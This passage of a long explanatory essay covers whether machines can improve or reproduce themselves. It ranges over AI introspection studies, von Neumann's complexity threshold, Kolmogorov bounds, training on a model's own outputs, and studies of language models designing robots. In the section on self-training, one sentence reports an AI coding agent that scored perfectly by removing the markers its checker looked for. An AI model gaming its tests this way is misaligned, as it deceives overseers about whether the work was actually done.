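The experiments they review have mixed results. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself beyond what its behaviour showed. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on grammar questions and found no such advantage. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found signals inside a model that distinguish people and things it can recall facts about from those it can't. When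 they altered these signals, the model made things up more or less often. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported an internal "J-space" that a model uses to monitor itself and to reason before it answers.

Results on self-correction are less encouraging. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models without outside feedback couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning, and often did worse after trying. In Self-Refine (2023), a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer. The gains levelled off after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

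That is a reasonable summary of the studies, though many of them tested models that are now well out of date. But the studies don't show that incomplete self-description is what limits the models, because the self-correction results point at least as much to a lack of feedback. If a model can't tell whether its answer to a mathematics problem is right, a list of its own weights probably wouldn't help, but an answer key would. The Darwin Gödel Machine got that kind of feedback on its coding tasks, and it more than doubled its score without access to its language model's weights.

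Eighty rounds is too few to show whether such gains can last. A better test would be to run the same improvement loop twice, once allowing changes to the weights and training program and once keeping them fixed, and see which version levelled off first. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether greater introspection would make the ability to improve jump suddenly or only rise gradually.

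## Can a machine design something more capable than itself?

A lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts. Examples like this have led people to suspect that a machine can make only machines simpler than itself. *Theoretical Background*, part of NASA's 1980 study of self-replicating factories, calls this "necessary degeneracy" and gives the usual example of an assembly line, which can make cars even though no number of cars could build an assembly line. If this were a general law, machines that designed and built their successors would get worse with every generation.

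The illustration proves little, since cars weren't designed to build anything. Von Neumann gave a better reason in his Illinois lectures. A machine that makes another must contain a complete description of it and rules for making it, so it seems that the maker must contain more than the product. But he also pointed out that today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones, which can't have contained descriptions of their distant descendants. He said that each observation seems obvious on its own, but that they lead to opposite conclusions.

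### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann argued that both conclusions are right, but for different machines. Below some minimum number of parts, called the complexity threshold, a machine can make only machines less complex than itself. Above it, a machine can make others that are equally complex or more so, and the process can become "explosive", with each generation exceeding the last.

Von Neumann called complexity "complication", meaning how difficult and involved a machine's tasks can be, however simple or intricate its structure. He admitted that this was vague and used the crudest possible measure, the number of parts. He thought the threshold would be in the millions of parts for machines built from one or two dozen simple kinds, though he had no good estimate.

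Pesavento's self-reproducing machine turned out much smaller than that, with about 150,000 cells including its tape. But any such number depends on the parts. *Theoretical Background* mentions a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. It has to add only one part. (Later theorists ranked machines by how many generations of descendants they could have.)

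Size can't be the whole explanation either. A car factory has far more parts than Langton's 86-cell loop, yet the loop makes offspring as complex as itself and the factory doesn't. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, interprets the threshold as the point at which machines become able to evolve. On this reading, a machine needs a stored description that it both decodes and copies, and the description must be in a language that can describe an endless variety of machines. Langton's loop decodes and copies its description, but its language is too limited because its signals can describe little except loops.

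Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the threshold by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. That would give a definite number once somebody had fixed the parts and the language. However, a loop that can never produce anything better than another loop would already be over the threshold, so the number would only mark where copying becomes possible.

### McMullin's map

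In 2000 Barry McMullin reconstructed von Neumann's argument as a kind of map, where each machine is a point and more complex machines are higher up. An arrow leads from one machine to another if the first can build the second. The old intuition that a machine can build only simpler machines means that every arrow points down.

Von Neumann's design provides a whole family of self-reproducing machines, one for each device D that the constructor can build. The machine can reproduce whether D is very simple or extremely complicated. But if copying were always perfect, every descendant of a machine with a simple D would have that same D.

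Changes to the tape can let a machine produce one more capable than itself. Suppose D is an arm, and B mistakenly copies the arm's description on the tape twice. The next machine built from that tape has two arms, and so do its descendants. A later mistake might make the second arm longer than the first. The copying mistakes have then produced a description of a machine with two different arms, which the original machine did not contain. So the argument that a maker must already contain a full description of its product fails here.

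A series of small changes can turn any machine in the family into any other, because adding, deleting and altering a finite number of marks can turn any tape into any other. As long as the changes don't affect A, B or C, and no version of D interferes with them, every machine along the way can reproduce. There is therefore an unbroken path from the simplest machine in the family to the most complex. But other arrows lead down or sideways, and the map doesn't show which ones a line of machines will follow. A more complex machine also isn't necessarily better, since a second arm might only get in the way of the first.

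A constructor could even produce more capable machines without making any mistakes. Suppose we attach a simple counter that writes every possible tape in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on), and the constructor tries to build from each one. Most tapes describe nothing that works, but every machine the constructor can build has a tape somewhere in the series. With unlimited time and parts, and if none of the products wrecked the constructor, it would eventually build machines far more complex and capable than itself.

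This settles whether a machine can *make* something more capable than itself, but we would hardly say the constructor designed these machines, because nothing in it separates the good ones from the rest. The difficult part is finding the right tape, which would take absurdly long this way. The tape of Pesavento's complete machine has 145,315 marks, and the number of tapes that come before it in the series is more than 43,000 digits long.

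### The description-length bound

A more exact version of the old intuition uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a low K because a very short program can print them. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* discusses an objection to self-improving minds that relies on this measure.

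Suppose a program p receives no input from outside, writes out a design x and stops. Then

```
K(x)  ≤  |p| + c
```

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the design. The inequality holds because p is a program that produces x, so the shortest such program can't be longer than p plus the fixed number of extra bits needed to run p in the chosen language. A program working alone therefore can't produce a design whose shortest description is much longer than the program.

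If p writes out a series of designs, we also have to specify which one we mean. To pick out the nth design we need the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, and a little more to mark where the number ends:

```
K(xₙ)  ≤  |p| + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c
```

Suppose p is a million bits long and has written out a billion designs. The two logarithmic terms come to about 40 bits, so each design has a K of at most about 1,000,040 bits plus the constant. The same bound applies to a program that repeatedly rewrites itself, with n as the version number. The leg program from the previous section is an extreme case, since only n changes from one version to the next.

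The constructor that builds from every tape doesn't violate the bound. Its program is short, but a tape of 1,000 marks comes after about 2^1,000 others, so specifying the tape's position takes about 1,000 bits, as much information as the tape can hold. Selecting a particular machine from this constructor's output therefore requires supplying practically the whole design.

### Why the bound doesn't limit ability

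The bound is correct, but description length is a poor measure of capability. A random tape has nearly the highest K possible for its length, yet a robot built from it would almost certainly not move. A commenter in an online debate, *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, points out that a universal computer can have a very short description and still run programs of any complexity. The extra complexity is in the programs that people give it.

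Some other measures give random patterns a low score. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) uses three of these, including a version of logical depth, which depends on how much computing it takes to produce an object from a short description. It proves that, by these measures, decidability places an absolute limit on the stable growth of complexity in systems that follow computable rules. Open-ended growth therefore requires undecidability. The halting problem shows that the behavior of a universal computer is undecidable in general, so this limit doesn't rule out open-ended growth in the programs it runs. But undecidability alone doesn't produce growth, and a program can be unpredictable without improving.

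Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for computing time. A few pages of code could define a perfect chess player that examines every possible continuation to the end of the game before each move. Its K is small, but there are far too many continuations for it to finish choosing even its first move in practice. Suppose another short program spends a month playing against itself and produces a player that finds a strong move in one second. According to the bound, the new player's K can't be much larger than that of the program that produced it. Yet the new player can win games, and it gained that ability from the month of computing, without any information from outside.

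The commenter makes a similar point about self-improvement, arguing in effect that a machine gains nothing by building another machine, because it can build only machines it could already have simulated. That might be true with unlimited time and memory. But the new machine may run much faster than the simulation, and a program can also improve itself by finding a faster program that does the same job.

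The bound also assumes that the program receives no input. When a robot tests something in the world, the results are input, and the bound becomes

```
K(x)  ≤  |p| + (bits of input) + c
```

A pass-or-fail test adds at most one bit of information, while each reading from a force sensor with 1,024 distinguishable levels can add ten. A robot that takes a hundred such readings a second could collect up to 86 million bits in a day. Most of these will be repetitive, so the real gain is smaller, but it has no fixed limit. Human designers also depend on tests and measurements to learn facts such as how much weight a steel beam can carry.

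Von Neumann said it was meaningless to call a machine good or bad, or fast or slow, without specifying its surroundings. This is another reason tests matter, and it is why the robots in the wet and dry warehouses had to test their floors.

### What blind search costs

In principle, a machine could improve on itself by trying designs and keeping the ones that pass a test. How long this takes depends on how rare good designs are. Suppose each possible design takes a certain number of bits to write down, only one design works, and the machine can test a million designs a second. Each test gives only a pass or a fail.

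| Length of design | Possible designs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37,000 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 billion years |

On average the machine would find the right design halfway through the search, which hardly helps. Eighty bits is about as much information as ten typed characters, but searching every 80-bit design would take nearly three times the age of the universe. A machine a million times faster could search only about 20 more bits in the same time. Physical tests are far slower. If a robot needed a minute to try each way of walking, even the 40-bit search would take two million years.

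The search is shorter if many designs work. If a million of the 80-bit designs were acceptable, finding one would take about as long as the 60-bit search. But the main way to save time is to use tests that give more guidance than pass or fail.

Suppose a lock has 80 switches and opens only when every switch is in the right position. A thief who knows nothing else has to try up to 2^80 combinations. If each switch clicks when it reaches its correct position, the thief needs at most 80 movements. The number of possible combinations is the same, but the thief can tell from the clicks which part of an attempt was right.

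Engineers can shorten the search by testing parts separately. At a million tests per second, searching every 80-bit design takes 38 billion years, but if the design splits into two 40-bit halves that can be tested separately, the search takes less than a month. This works only to the extent that the halves are independent. A heavier arm may need a stronger leg, so the leg that does best in a separate test may not be the best one for the robot.

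The language of description can also make a search easier. Rocha notes that a gene specifies only the order of a protein's amino acids, and the chain then folds into a working shape according to the laws of chemistry. If the physical properties of the parts determine more of the result, the descriptions can be shorter and there are fewer to search. Rocha adds that small changes easily ruin descriptions that control every detail, whereas less exact control makes a system more tolerant of change but reduces the range of things it can become.

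A universal computer can run guided searches, such as those that breed new robot bodies from the better candidates, but universality doesn't supply the guidance. The computer could also search for a good method by trying all short programs and seeing which one finds good designs, but that is another blind search. If the method takes 80 bits to write and nothing indicates when a program is close to it, the last row of the table applies again.

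Learning programs built to improve themselves have often stopped improving at a disappointingly low level, and some researchers came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". These failures are good evidence about those programs. It remains an open question whether there is a level of learning ability above which a program can keep improving indefinitely, as there is a level above which a machine can compute anything computable.

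### Training on one's own outputs

Language models seem to offer much of the guidance that blind search lacks, because training on human writing lets them propose quite plausible designs. According to a mathematical argument from January 2026, such a model can't improve by training on its own proposals unless something other than its own outputs determines what counts as better.

The argument treats a model as a set of probabilities for producing different texts. Let P be the probabilities in the real world, and Qₜ those of the model after t rounds of training. In each round the model trains on a mixture:

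```
training data  =  α P  +  (1 − α) Qₜ
```

Here α is the share of training data that comes fresh from the world. Standard training rewards the model for matching its training data as closely as possible. If α is zero, all the data come from the model itself, so the model already matches them as well as it can, and perfect training would not change it.

Real training is imperfect because it uses a finite sample. Suppose a model mentions a rare fact in one of every thousand texts, and its successor trains on a thousand of its texts. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37 percent. If the successor then never mentions it, later models can't recover it from the successor's texts. Such small errors accumulate, and successive models describe the world less accurately. Fresh data reduce the accumulated error. With α at 0.1, each round removes about a tenth of the existing error,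 so about a third remains after ten rounds, not counting new errors introduced in those rounds.

Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues on a related decline called model collapse, in which successive models lose diversity as they train on earlier models' outputs. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a separate obstacle from lack of introspection, since it could affect even a model with a perfect description of itself. Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they learn only from one another, because nothing corrects the mistakes they share.

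The argument doesn't apply to a system whose proposals are checked by a test that the system can't influence. A model can write a program and measure how fast it runs, submit a proof to a proof checker, or design an experiment and use the measurements. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero improved by playing board games against itself, so all its games were synthetic, but the rules decided who won. The test therefore has to be independent of the model's own evaluation, though it can run on the same computer. The argument also doesn't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its agents had to solve coding tasks that they didn't set.

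A second language model is a less reliable judge, because it may approve the first model's mistakes if both learned from the same data. A simple fixed test can also fail, even when it is independent of the model. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

An imperfect test can guide improvement, provided that its errors don't all favour the same bad designs. Suppose a test is right only 60 percent of the time, but its errors are independent from one run to the next. After 101 runs, the majority result is right about 98 percent of the time. One version of the argument requires a perfect test, which is too strict and would exclude nearly everything outside mathematics and games.

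The argument also leaves out that more computing time can improve a model's answers. A model might spend an hour reasoning about a problem and then train itself to give the same answer immediately. Its training data would come from a slower and perhaps better process than its usual quick answers, so the mixture above wouldn't describe this case. The model could become faster and more accurate without any new facts. But the gain depends on the slow answers being better, and it ends when the model has learned everything its slow reasoning can work out.

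For robot design, the independent test is usually a physical trial or a simulation. A simulation is much faster, and a design can fail in it even if the model gave that design high confidence. But a simulation is itself a program based on somebody's knowledge of the world, so an error in it can cause a search to choose a bad design, just as a false axiom can cause a Gödel machine to make a bad change to itself.

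## Programs that design robot bodies

For more than thirty years, programs have produced robot bodies that no engineer drew. The early programs changed designs at random and kept those that performed best. Several recent ones use language models, which can start from much more plausible designs. Both kinds run on ordinary computers and depend heavily on simulation.

### The design loop

Most of these programs repeat the same loop of steps. People supply something at every step, though how much varies a good deal between systems.

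| Step | What the program does | What people usually supply |
|---|---|---|
| Represent a body | Writes it down as parts, sizes and joints | The format and the list of allowed parts |
| Propose variants | Alters old descriptions or writes new ones | Rules for making changes, or a trained language model |
| Simulate | Calculates how each body would move | A physics program, with figures for friction, strength and motor power |
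| Score | Turns the movement into a number or a pass | The goal and a way to measure it |
| Revise | Keeps the promising designs and goes back to proposing | A limit on the number of attempts |
| Fabricate | Writes files for a 3D printer or a parts list | Motors, wiring, assembly and often corrections |

This loop counts as designing, not just building, but the program compares bodies only by what the score measures. Suppose people want a robot that walks, and they score each body by how far its highest point has moved after five seconds. A tall tower that falls over would score well. The program would have worked correctly, so people would have to write a better score.

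### Why body and controller go together

A robot's controller is the program that tells its motors what to do. The same body can walk with one controller and fall over with another, so a program can't score a body by itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, write the problem as one search inside another:

```
c*(b)      =  the controller c that gives body b its highest score, R(b, c)
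best body  =  the body b with the highest R(b, c*(b))
```

The outer search goes through bodies. For each body, the inner search trains a controller.

Suppose a controller trained for an older robot moves body A three metres and body B one metre. With a controller trained for each body, A moves four metres and B moves nine. A program that reused the old controller would discard B, the better body. This problem is common because, as Wang and colleagues point out, even a minor change to a body can make its controller useless.

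Training a new controller for each body is slow. At ten minutes per body, 10,000 bodies would take one computer 69 days. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) calls this a central bottleneck in robot design and suggests that each new design could start from what earlier ones had learned.

A method that needs less computation is to drive every body with the same simple signal and see which goes farthest. Debnath and Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, used this method and then checked it by training controllers for 31 designs. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.355, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A search that relies on this method may therefore choose quite poor bodies.

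The body can also do some of the controller's work. Wang and colleagues give the example of walking machines that keep a steady gait without software, purely because of their shape and weight. Such machines can do very little else, and they work only in the conditions they were made for.

### From virtual creatures to grammars

In 1994, Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together. The creatures were made of jointed blocks and controlled by small neural networks. Each creature's description was a graph whose nodes described blocks and whose links showed where to attach more. The program could use a node several times, so one description of a leg could produce many legs, as with the six-legged robot earlier. Sims's program altered and combined descriptions at random, and in one version it made pairs of creatures compete for possession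 of a cube. The winners' descriptions went on to the next generation.

Sims's creatures existed only on a computer, but in 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a similar process to produce physical robots. Their program evolved bodies made of bars and motors, controlled by simple neural networks, and scored each one by how far it travelled in simulation. A 3D printer then made the bodies, and people fitted the motors. The robots could only crawl across a floor.

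Random changes often produce impossible bodies, such as one with a leg that isn't attached to anything. One remedy is a grammar, a set of rules for building a body the way the rules of a language build a sentence. RoboGrammar, from 2020, used this approach to find robots suited to different kinds of ground. Debnath and Choudhury's grammar has rules that add a torso, add a limb, add a joint, extend a limb and end a limb. For a robot with six legs, the rules place a leg about every 60 degrees around the torso, so the legs can't all end up on one side.

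One grammar, a set of rules for constructing robot bodies, produced only structurally valid ones. Methods that edited bodies without the rules produced valid ones between 0 and 82 percent of the time. In a harder test, where very few bodies met all the requirements, 95 percent of the changes made with the grammar gave an acceptable body. None of the 6,000 bodies whose dimensions were chosen independently was acceptable.

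The grammar didn't lead to better robots, though. Debnath and Choudhury compared their search method with 29 others, and it did no better than the strongest general-purpose methods. All the methods chose among bodies that the same grammar had built, which rules out impossible bodies but doesn't guarantee that the rest can walk. The comparison therefore shows that a specialised search adds little once a grammar has excluded the impossible bodies, but it doesn't show how well the same methods would do without a grammar.

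A grammar also limits the designs a program can produce. If the rules provide only for legs, the program will never produce a robot with wheels. Language models can write in the general file formats that engineers use, so they aren't confined to one family of bodies.

### A gorilla robot from GPT-6 Astra

In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked four of OpenAI's language models to design a small robot gorilla. Each language model received a picture of the general shape, descriptions of what the robot should do, specifications and 3D models of suitable motors, and official examples of how to assemble the motors. The examples helped the language models work out how motors, brackets and screws connect, instead of just putting parts where they looked right. Each had to produce printable parts and a matching simulation model.

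Li and colleagues then applied 23 checks to each design before anyone printed it. Ten were about making and assembling the parts, six about strength, weight, screws and cables, and seven about movement. Two of the movement checks required the robot to perform a task. It had to wave its left hand while standing on the other three limbs, and to swing forward on its front palms with both rear feet off the ground for at least half a second.

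| Checks passed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and assembly (10) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mechanics and motors (6) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Motion and tasks (7) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (23) | 15 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.5 passed only the four checks that every model passed, which were mostly bookkeeping. Its parts fitted in the printer, its files preserved the parts' shapes, its parts list was complete, and its simulation model had the right joints. But in its design the torso ran into the upper arm. In Sol's design a forearm cut into a rear leg, and in Terra's a side plate cut into the elbow motor. Other common faults were missing mounting holes and too little room around the motors.

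GPT-6 Astra passed every check that any other model passed, and the eight it failed were ones that all four failed. These eight were

- whether parts would still fit if they came out slightly the wrong size;
- whether there was room to insert parts and tools;
- whether the screw connections were sound;
- whether any parts of the assembled robot overlapped;
- whether the robot followed the planned motion closely enough in simulation;
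- whether it kept enough clearance while moving;
- whether the load-bearing parts were strong enough;
- whether the cables could bend and twist safely.

The first of these shows what kind of knowledge was missing. A 2 mm screw fits a 2 mm hole on a drawing, but a printed hole may come out 0.2 mm too narrow and the screw may be 0.05 mm too thick. The hole may also be 0.2 mm out of place, and assembly may add another 0.1 mm of position error. Position errors can be in any direction, so they count twice across the width of the hole. To be sure the screw goes in, the designer has to make the hole more than 2.85 mm wide.

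Each model produced only one design, so the totals can't separate a model's ability from its luck on that attempt. The totals also give every check the same weight, although a robot with overlapping parts can't be assembled and one that strays six degrees from its planned motion may still work. GPT-6 Astra ran the check programs for all four designs, including its own, but the verdicts came from measurements with stated limits. The gap between 15 and 4 is large enough to suggest a real difference between those two models, but Terra's lead of one check over Sol means very little.

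People corrected the remaining faults in the gorilla, printed it in plastic and fitted eight motors, two in each limb, so the finished robot was partly their design.

A separate system from the same research, RoboForge, trained the robot to move. GPT-6 Astra writes a reference motion and a reward, which is a formula for scoring attempts, and a learning program trains a controller in simulation. GPT-6 Astra then examines the results. If the robot failed, the model attributes the failure to the motion or the reward, revises that part and starts another round of training, up to three rounds in all. In a simulated handstand, for example, the gorilla kept its balance after the model revised the motion so that the legs folded inward first.

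RoboForge was tested on 19 tasks with four robots, and 57 people rated videos of the results from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.97, compared with 3.60 when the model made no changes after the first training run. On the physical gorilla robot, the walking and waving controllers from simulation worked without modification.

However, RoboForge never changes the body. If the gorilla had kept falling because its legs were too short, the system could have looked for another way to move, but it could not have tried longer legs. The project automates much of the work on both the body and the controller, but it does not combine them into the double search that Wang and colleagues describe.

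### Other ways to use a language model

Some systems give the language model less to do and leave the rest to ordinary programs. *RobotDesignGPT* (Sontakke, Kumar and Ha, 2026) uses an older model, GPT-4o, to turn an animal's name and picture into a jointed body. When the model gave exact joint positions, it often left gaps between parts or made them overlap. The system therefore asks it only for a direction, such as "down and to the left from the middle of the torso", and a short program calculates where a line in that direction meets the torso's surface. The model then compares a picture of its design with the reference picture and makes corrections.

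The system produced 20 creatures, from a turtle with six joints to a crab with thirty, after an average of 2.15 rounds of comments from a person. In a survey, 44 people rated the creatures' resemblance to the intended animals at an average of 2.93 out of 5, and some of the knees bent the wrong way. Resemblance is a weak test of a robot, however, and Sontakke and colleagues left out motor strength and weight distribution and built none of the designs.

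*Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to give GPT-5 feedback on the robots it designs. The robots bend along much of their length, like an elephant's trunk, when motors pull on cords. A program loads the design into the simulator, runs each motor and reads the sensors. If a motor has no effect, or the body shakes or hits itself, the program reports the fault to GPT-5 in words. A second copy of GPT-5 checks whether the design makes sense for the task.

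When the researchers asked GPT-5 for complete designs without feedback, almost none were usable. With the feedback, 96.2 percent were valid, and each design took about nine minutes and cost 73 cents on average. After standard training, about 27 percent could do their task. The rate ranged from 79 percent for pushing a button to zero for brushing a wall with controlled force. Every design got the same basic training, so some failures may have been due to the controller rather than the body.

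Chen and colleagues built three of the most successful designs, and all three worked. Others couldn't be built, because the simulator let the model use cords that ran straight through solid parts of the robot and motors far more powerful for their size than any real ones.

*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) describes a third method, in which GPT-5.5 writes the equations that a good design must satisfy instead of choosing the design itself. One equation sets a wheeled robot's speed equal to the wheel's circumference times the number of turns per second. A motor that turns a wheel 6 centimetres in diameter five times a second moves the robot at 0.94 metres a second, which is too slow if the robot has to reach one metre a second. A person checks and corrects the equations. Then an optimiser searches catalogues of real parts for the combinations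 that best trade off cost, speed and payload.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to choose the parts directly, 15 times for a small quadcopter and 15 times for a line-following robot. Of these 30 designs, 23 broke at least one requirement. The other seven used parts with missing data, so nobody could confirm that they would work.

That result depends on the final set of equations, which might be wrong. An engineer independently wrote another set for the line-following robot. Of the 69 best designs under the engineer's equations, only 29 definitely met the requirements of the first set. Of the 34 best designs under the first set, only 7 definitely met the engineer's requirements. The biggest disagreement was about how much of a battery's listed energy a robot can actually use. Wilhelm and colleagues don't treat either set as the truth. Their method lets an engineer find the assumption about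 the battery, test a battery and correct the number. The assumption behind a choice is much harder to find when a language model simply names a battery.

### Testing designs on a real course

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about whether such designs work. Four coding agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, had a stock of about 3,000 toy-brick parts and motors. For each task, an agent had to design a robot and a timed program for its motors that would get it over an obstacle, such as a wall, a gap or a rope. The tasks covered ten obstacles at three levels of difficulty. The agents had 30 simulations for each task and, if they failed, 30 more in which they could add a 3D-printed part of their own design. People then built the designs that passed in simulation and ran their programs unchanged.

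Two older methods got the same parts and, at first, the same number of simulations, 30. One chose designs at random, and the other evolved them much as Sims had done. Neither passed any tasks. With ten times as many simulations, they passed at most 20 percent of the easiest tasks. Evolution normally needs far more attempts than this, so the comparison mainly shows how much searching an agent's engineering knowledge can save. The strongest agent, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, passed with its first idea in more than half of its runs. But when it had to produce a design in one go, without testing it in the simulator, it passed only two of the 30 tasks.

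The first simulator used publicly available figures for the parts and was badly wrong. People built 15 robots that had passed in simulation, and none got over the real obstacle in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, gears came apart and long frames sagged. An agent then asked for measurements, which people took. One showed that a connecting pin held 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the 24.5 used in the simulator. The agent used the measurements and videos of the failed runs to correct the simulator.

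The corrected simulator was much better, though harder obstacles still exposed its errors.

| Level | Tasks that agents passed in simulation | Passing designs that also worked in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 77% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% |
| 3 | 48% | 42% |

For the two easier levels, Nehme and colleagues then gave each agent videos of its own robot's failure and let it change both the design and its copy of the simulator. In one case, spoked wheels had climbed over a row of bumps in simulation but spun uselessly against a real one. Opus 5.5 reduced the friction in its simulator until the simulated robot failed in the same way, then designed a robot with leg-like wheels and a different gear, which got across. Overall, the number of failures fell from 18 to 5, and the share of designs that worked in reality rose from 73 to 93 percent. The agents had seen the robots fail on the same course,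 so the improvement shows that they can repair a design, but not that their next new design would be more reliable.

Each agent also had to design one robot for all ten obstacles at the easiest level. None of these robots crossed more than six, although every agent had crossed at least nine using separate robots. The obstacles suit different bodies, since a robot should be narrow for a narrow bridge, have high clearance for bumps, and be light and able to hang for a rope. Splitting the work among several copies of a model raised the best result to seven.

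### What limits these programs

Programs do design robots, at least small ones made from available parts for a stated task. People had to correct the gorilla, but the people who assembled the RoboBuilder robots followed the agents' instructions, and most of those robots worked. People also chose the tasks and supplied the motors, but a human engineer usually works to somebody else's brief and buys motors too. Von Neumann similarly set aside half of his problem by assuming a lake full of working parts.

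A lack of universal computation doesn't explain the failures, since the random search that passed no tasks and the agents that passed nearly all the easy ones both ran on ordinary computers.

Knowledge of physical things explains a good deal of the difference. An agent with rough knowledge of how a rope-climbing machine works starts its search near a good design and avoids most of the blind search. A model that lacks information about how much room a screwdriver needs will design a robot that nobody can put together. Some of this knowledge is in textbooks and manuals, and newer models seem to have more of it. But finding out how strong a particular pin is requires testing it or asking somebody who has.

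Errors in the simulator are harder to deal with, because a search favours designs that exploit them, and more computing makes this worse. Only tests outside the simulator can reveal the problem. In RoboBuilder, people spent an estimated 240 hours on these tests for 135 robots.

The remaining limit is that these programs optimise only the goals people give them. No task in RoboBuilder rewarded robots that were easy to assemble, so the agents didn't try to design them that way. A typical successful robot had 2.6 times as many pieces as the leanest robot that did the same task, and took about 80 minutes to put together. When the agents had to reduce a robot's weight, they typically cut it by 30 to 48 percent. Wang and colleagues note that most research of this kind designs one robot for one task. Being a good household robot is a much vaguer goal, and a program can't optimise for it until somebody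 decides how to measure it.

### A robot that designs its own successor

None of these robots designed anything itself. The RoboBuilder robots carried a battery and motors and followed a fixed timetable, while the gorilla took its commands from a PC. The design program ran elsewhere in both cases.

We could still count a RoboBuilder robot and its agent as one system. The robot failed, the agent studied the failure, and people built a changed version, so the system redesigned itself once using its own experience. But although the new robot had better wheels, the agent was no better at designing. For a line of machines to improve by designing their successors, each successor has to take over the design work, and some of the changes have to make it better at that work.

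*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for recursive improvement in robots. It treats a robot as a language model, the software around that model and a body, any of which may change. It counts an improvement as recursive only if the change also affects the process that produces improvements. To check this, researchers would compare the changed process with a frozen copy of the old one and see which makes the better next improvement. A new gripper could pass if it let a robot build and try out more prototypes. Dong and colleagues found few systems of any kind that make such a change.

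Some robots alter their own bodies. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) describes one from 2019 that used a computer model of its own body to work out how to reach it. The robot could tighten its own screws and attach hooks to itself to carry more bags. This physical robot made practical use of its own description, but only to repair itself or add an accessory.

The modular robots in *Robot Metabolism* (2024) can join into larger robots, fold from flat shapes into three-dimensional ones, and replace lost parts with others they find. One robot can also help another grow. They may get outside help only from robots made of the same components. The demonstrations concern how robots carry out these changes of form, and a robot that invents its own next form is still a hope for the future.

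*ECo-MoE* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Chen Yu and Sam Kriegman titled *Robots that redesign themselves through kinematic self-destruction*. A robot that improved itself by destroying part of its own structure would be redesigning itself, but it would not be making a successor. According to its subtitle, *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025) is a call for designing the bodies and controllers of humanoid robots together.

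Some programs design whole robots, and some robots modify themselves, but none of these systems includes a robot that designs a complete successor and passes the design work on to it. Building is one of the missing abilities. Nehme and colleagues, whose robots were all built by hand, list robots that can build and test an agent's designs as future work.

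## Robots that build robots: errors, parts and today's factories

If a program designs a better robot, something still has to build it. On von Neumann's grid, building is exact, because every cell is either in the right state or in a wrong one. A real arm can put a screw a tenth of a millimetre out of place, and if that screw holds a new arm together, the new arm may be less accurate than the old one. A real robot also needs a supply of parts, whereas von Neumann imagined a machine that found its parts floating in a lake.

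### Why copies of copies get worse

Von Neumann's tape keeps copying errors from building up in a design, just as a key code does for a key. If a locksmith copies a house key, then copies the copy, and so on, each cut is a few hundredths of a millimetre off, and eventually the key no longer turns. The errors don't add up if the locksmith instead cuts every key from its code, a row of digits that gives the depth of each notch. Even if someone writes a 4 badly, the next person can still read it as a 4 and write it clearly.

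The tape doesn't prevent errors in the machine that reads it, though. A robot with a perfect description can still be slightly crooked, and it may build its offspring more crookedly still. If an arm one metre long has its shoulder half a degree out, its hand is nearly 9 mm from where it should be. If the hand then puts one end of a 100 mm bracket 9 mm out of place, the offspring's bracket is 5 degrees out, ten times the parent's error.

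### Generation rank

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, gave an exact version of von Neumann's complexity threshold by counting generations instead of parts. Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, set out the definitions. A machine works on a resource and produces an outcome, which may or may not be another machine. We can then sort the machines into sets, each inside the one before:

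```
M0  =  all the machines
M1  =  the machines that can make a machine
M2  =  the machines that can make a machine in M1
M3  =  the machines that can make a machine in M2, and so on
```

A machine's generation rank is the number of the last set it belongs to. If the sets stop shrinking, the machines that remain have full rank, which is the number of the set where the shrinking stopped.

Suppose a workshop has a robot that can build lathes and other robots, a lathe that can make presses, and a press that can make only washers.

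| Machine | What it can make | Sets it belongs to | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Robots and lathes | M0, M1, M2 and all later sets | 2 (full) |
| Lathe | Presses | M0 and M1 | 1 |
| Press | Washers | M0 | 0 |

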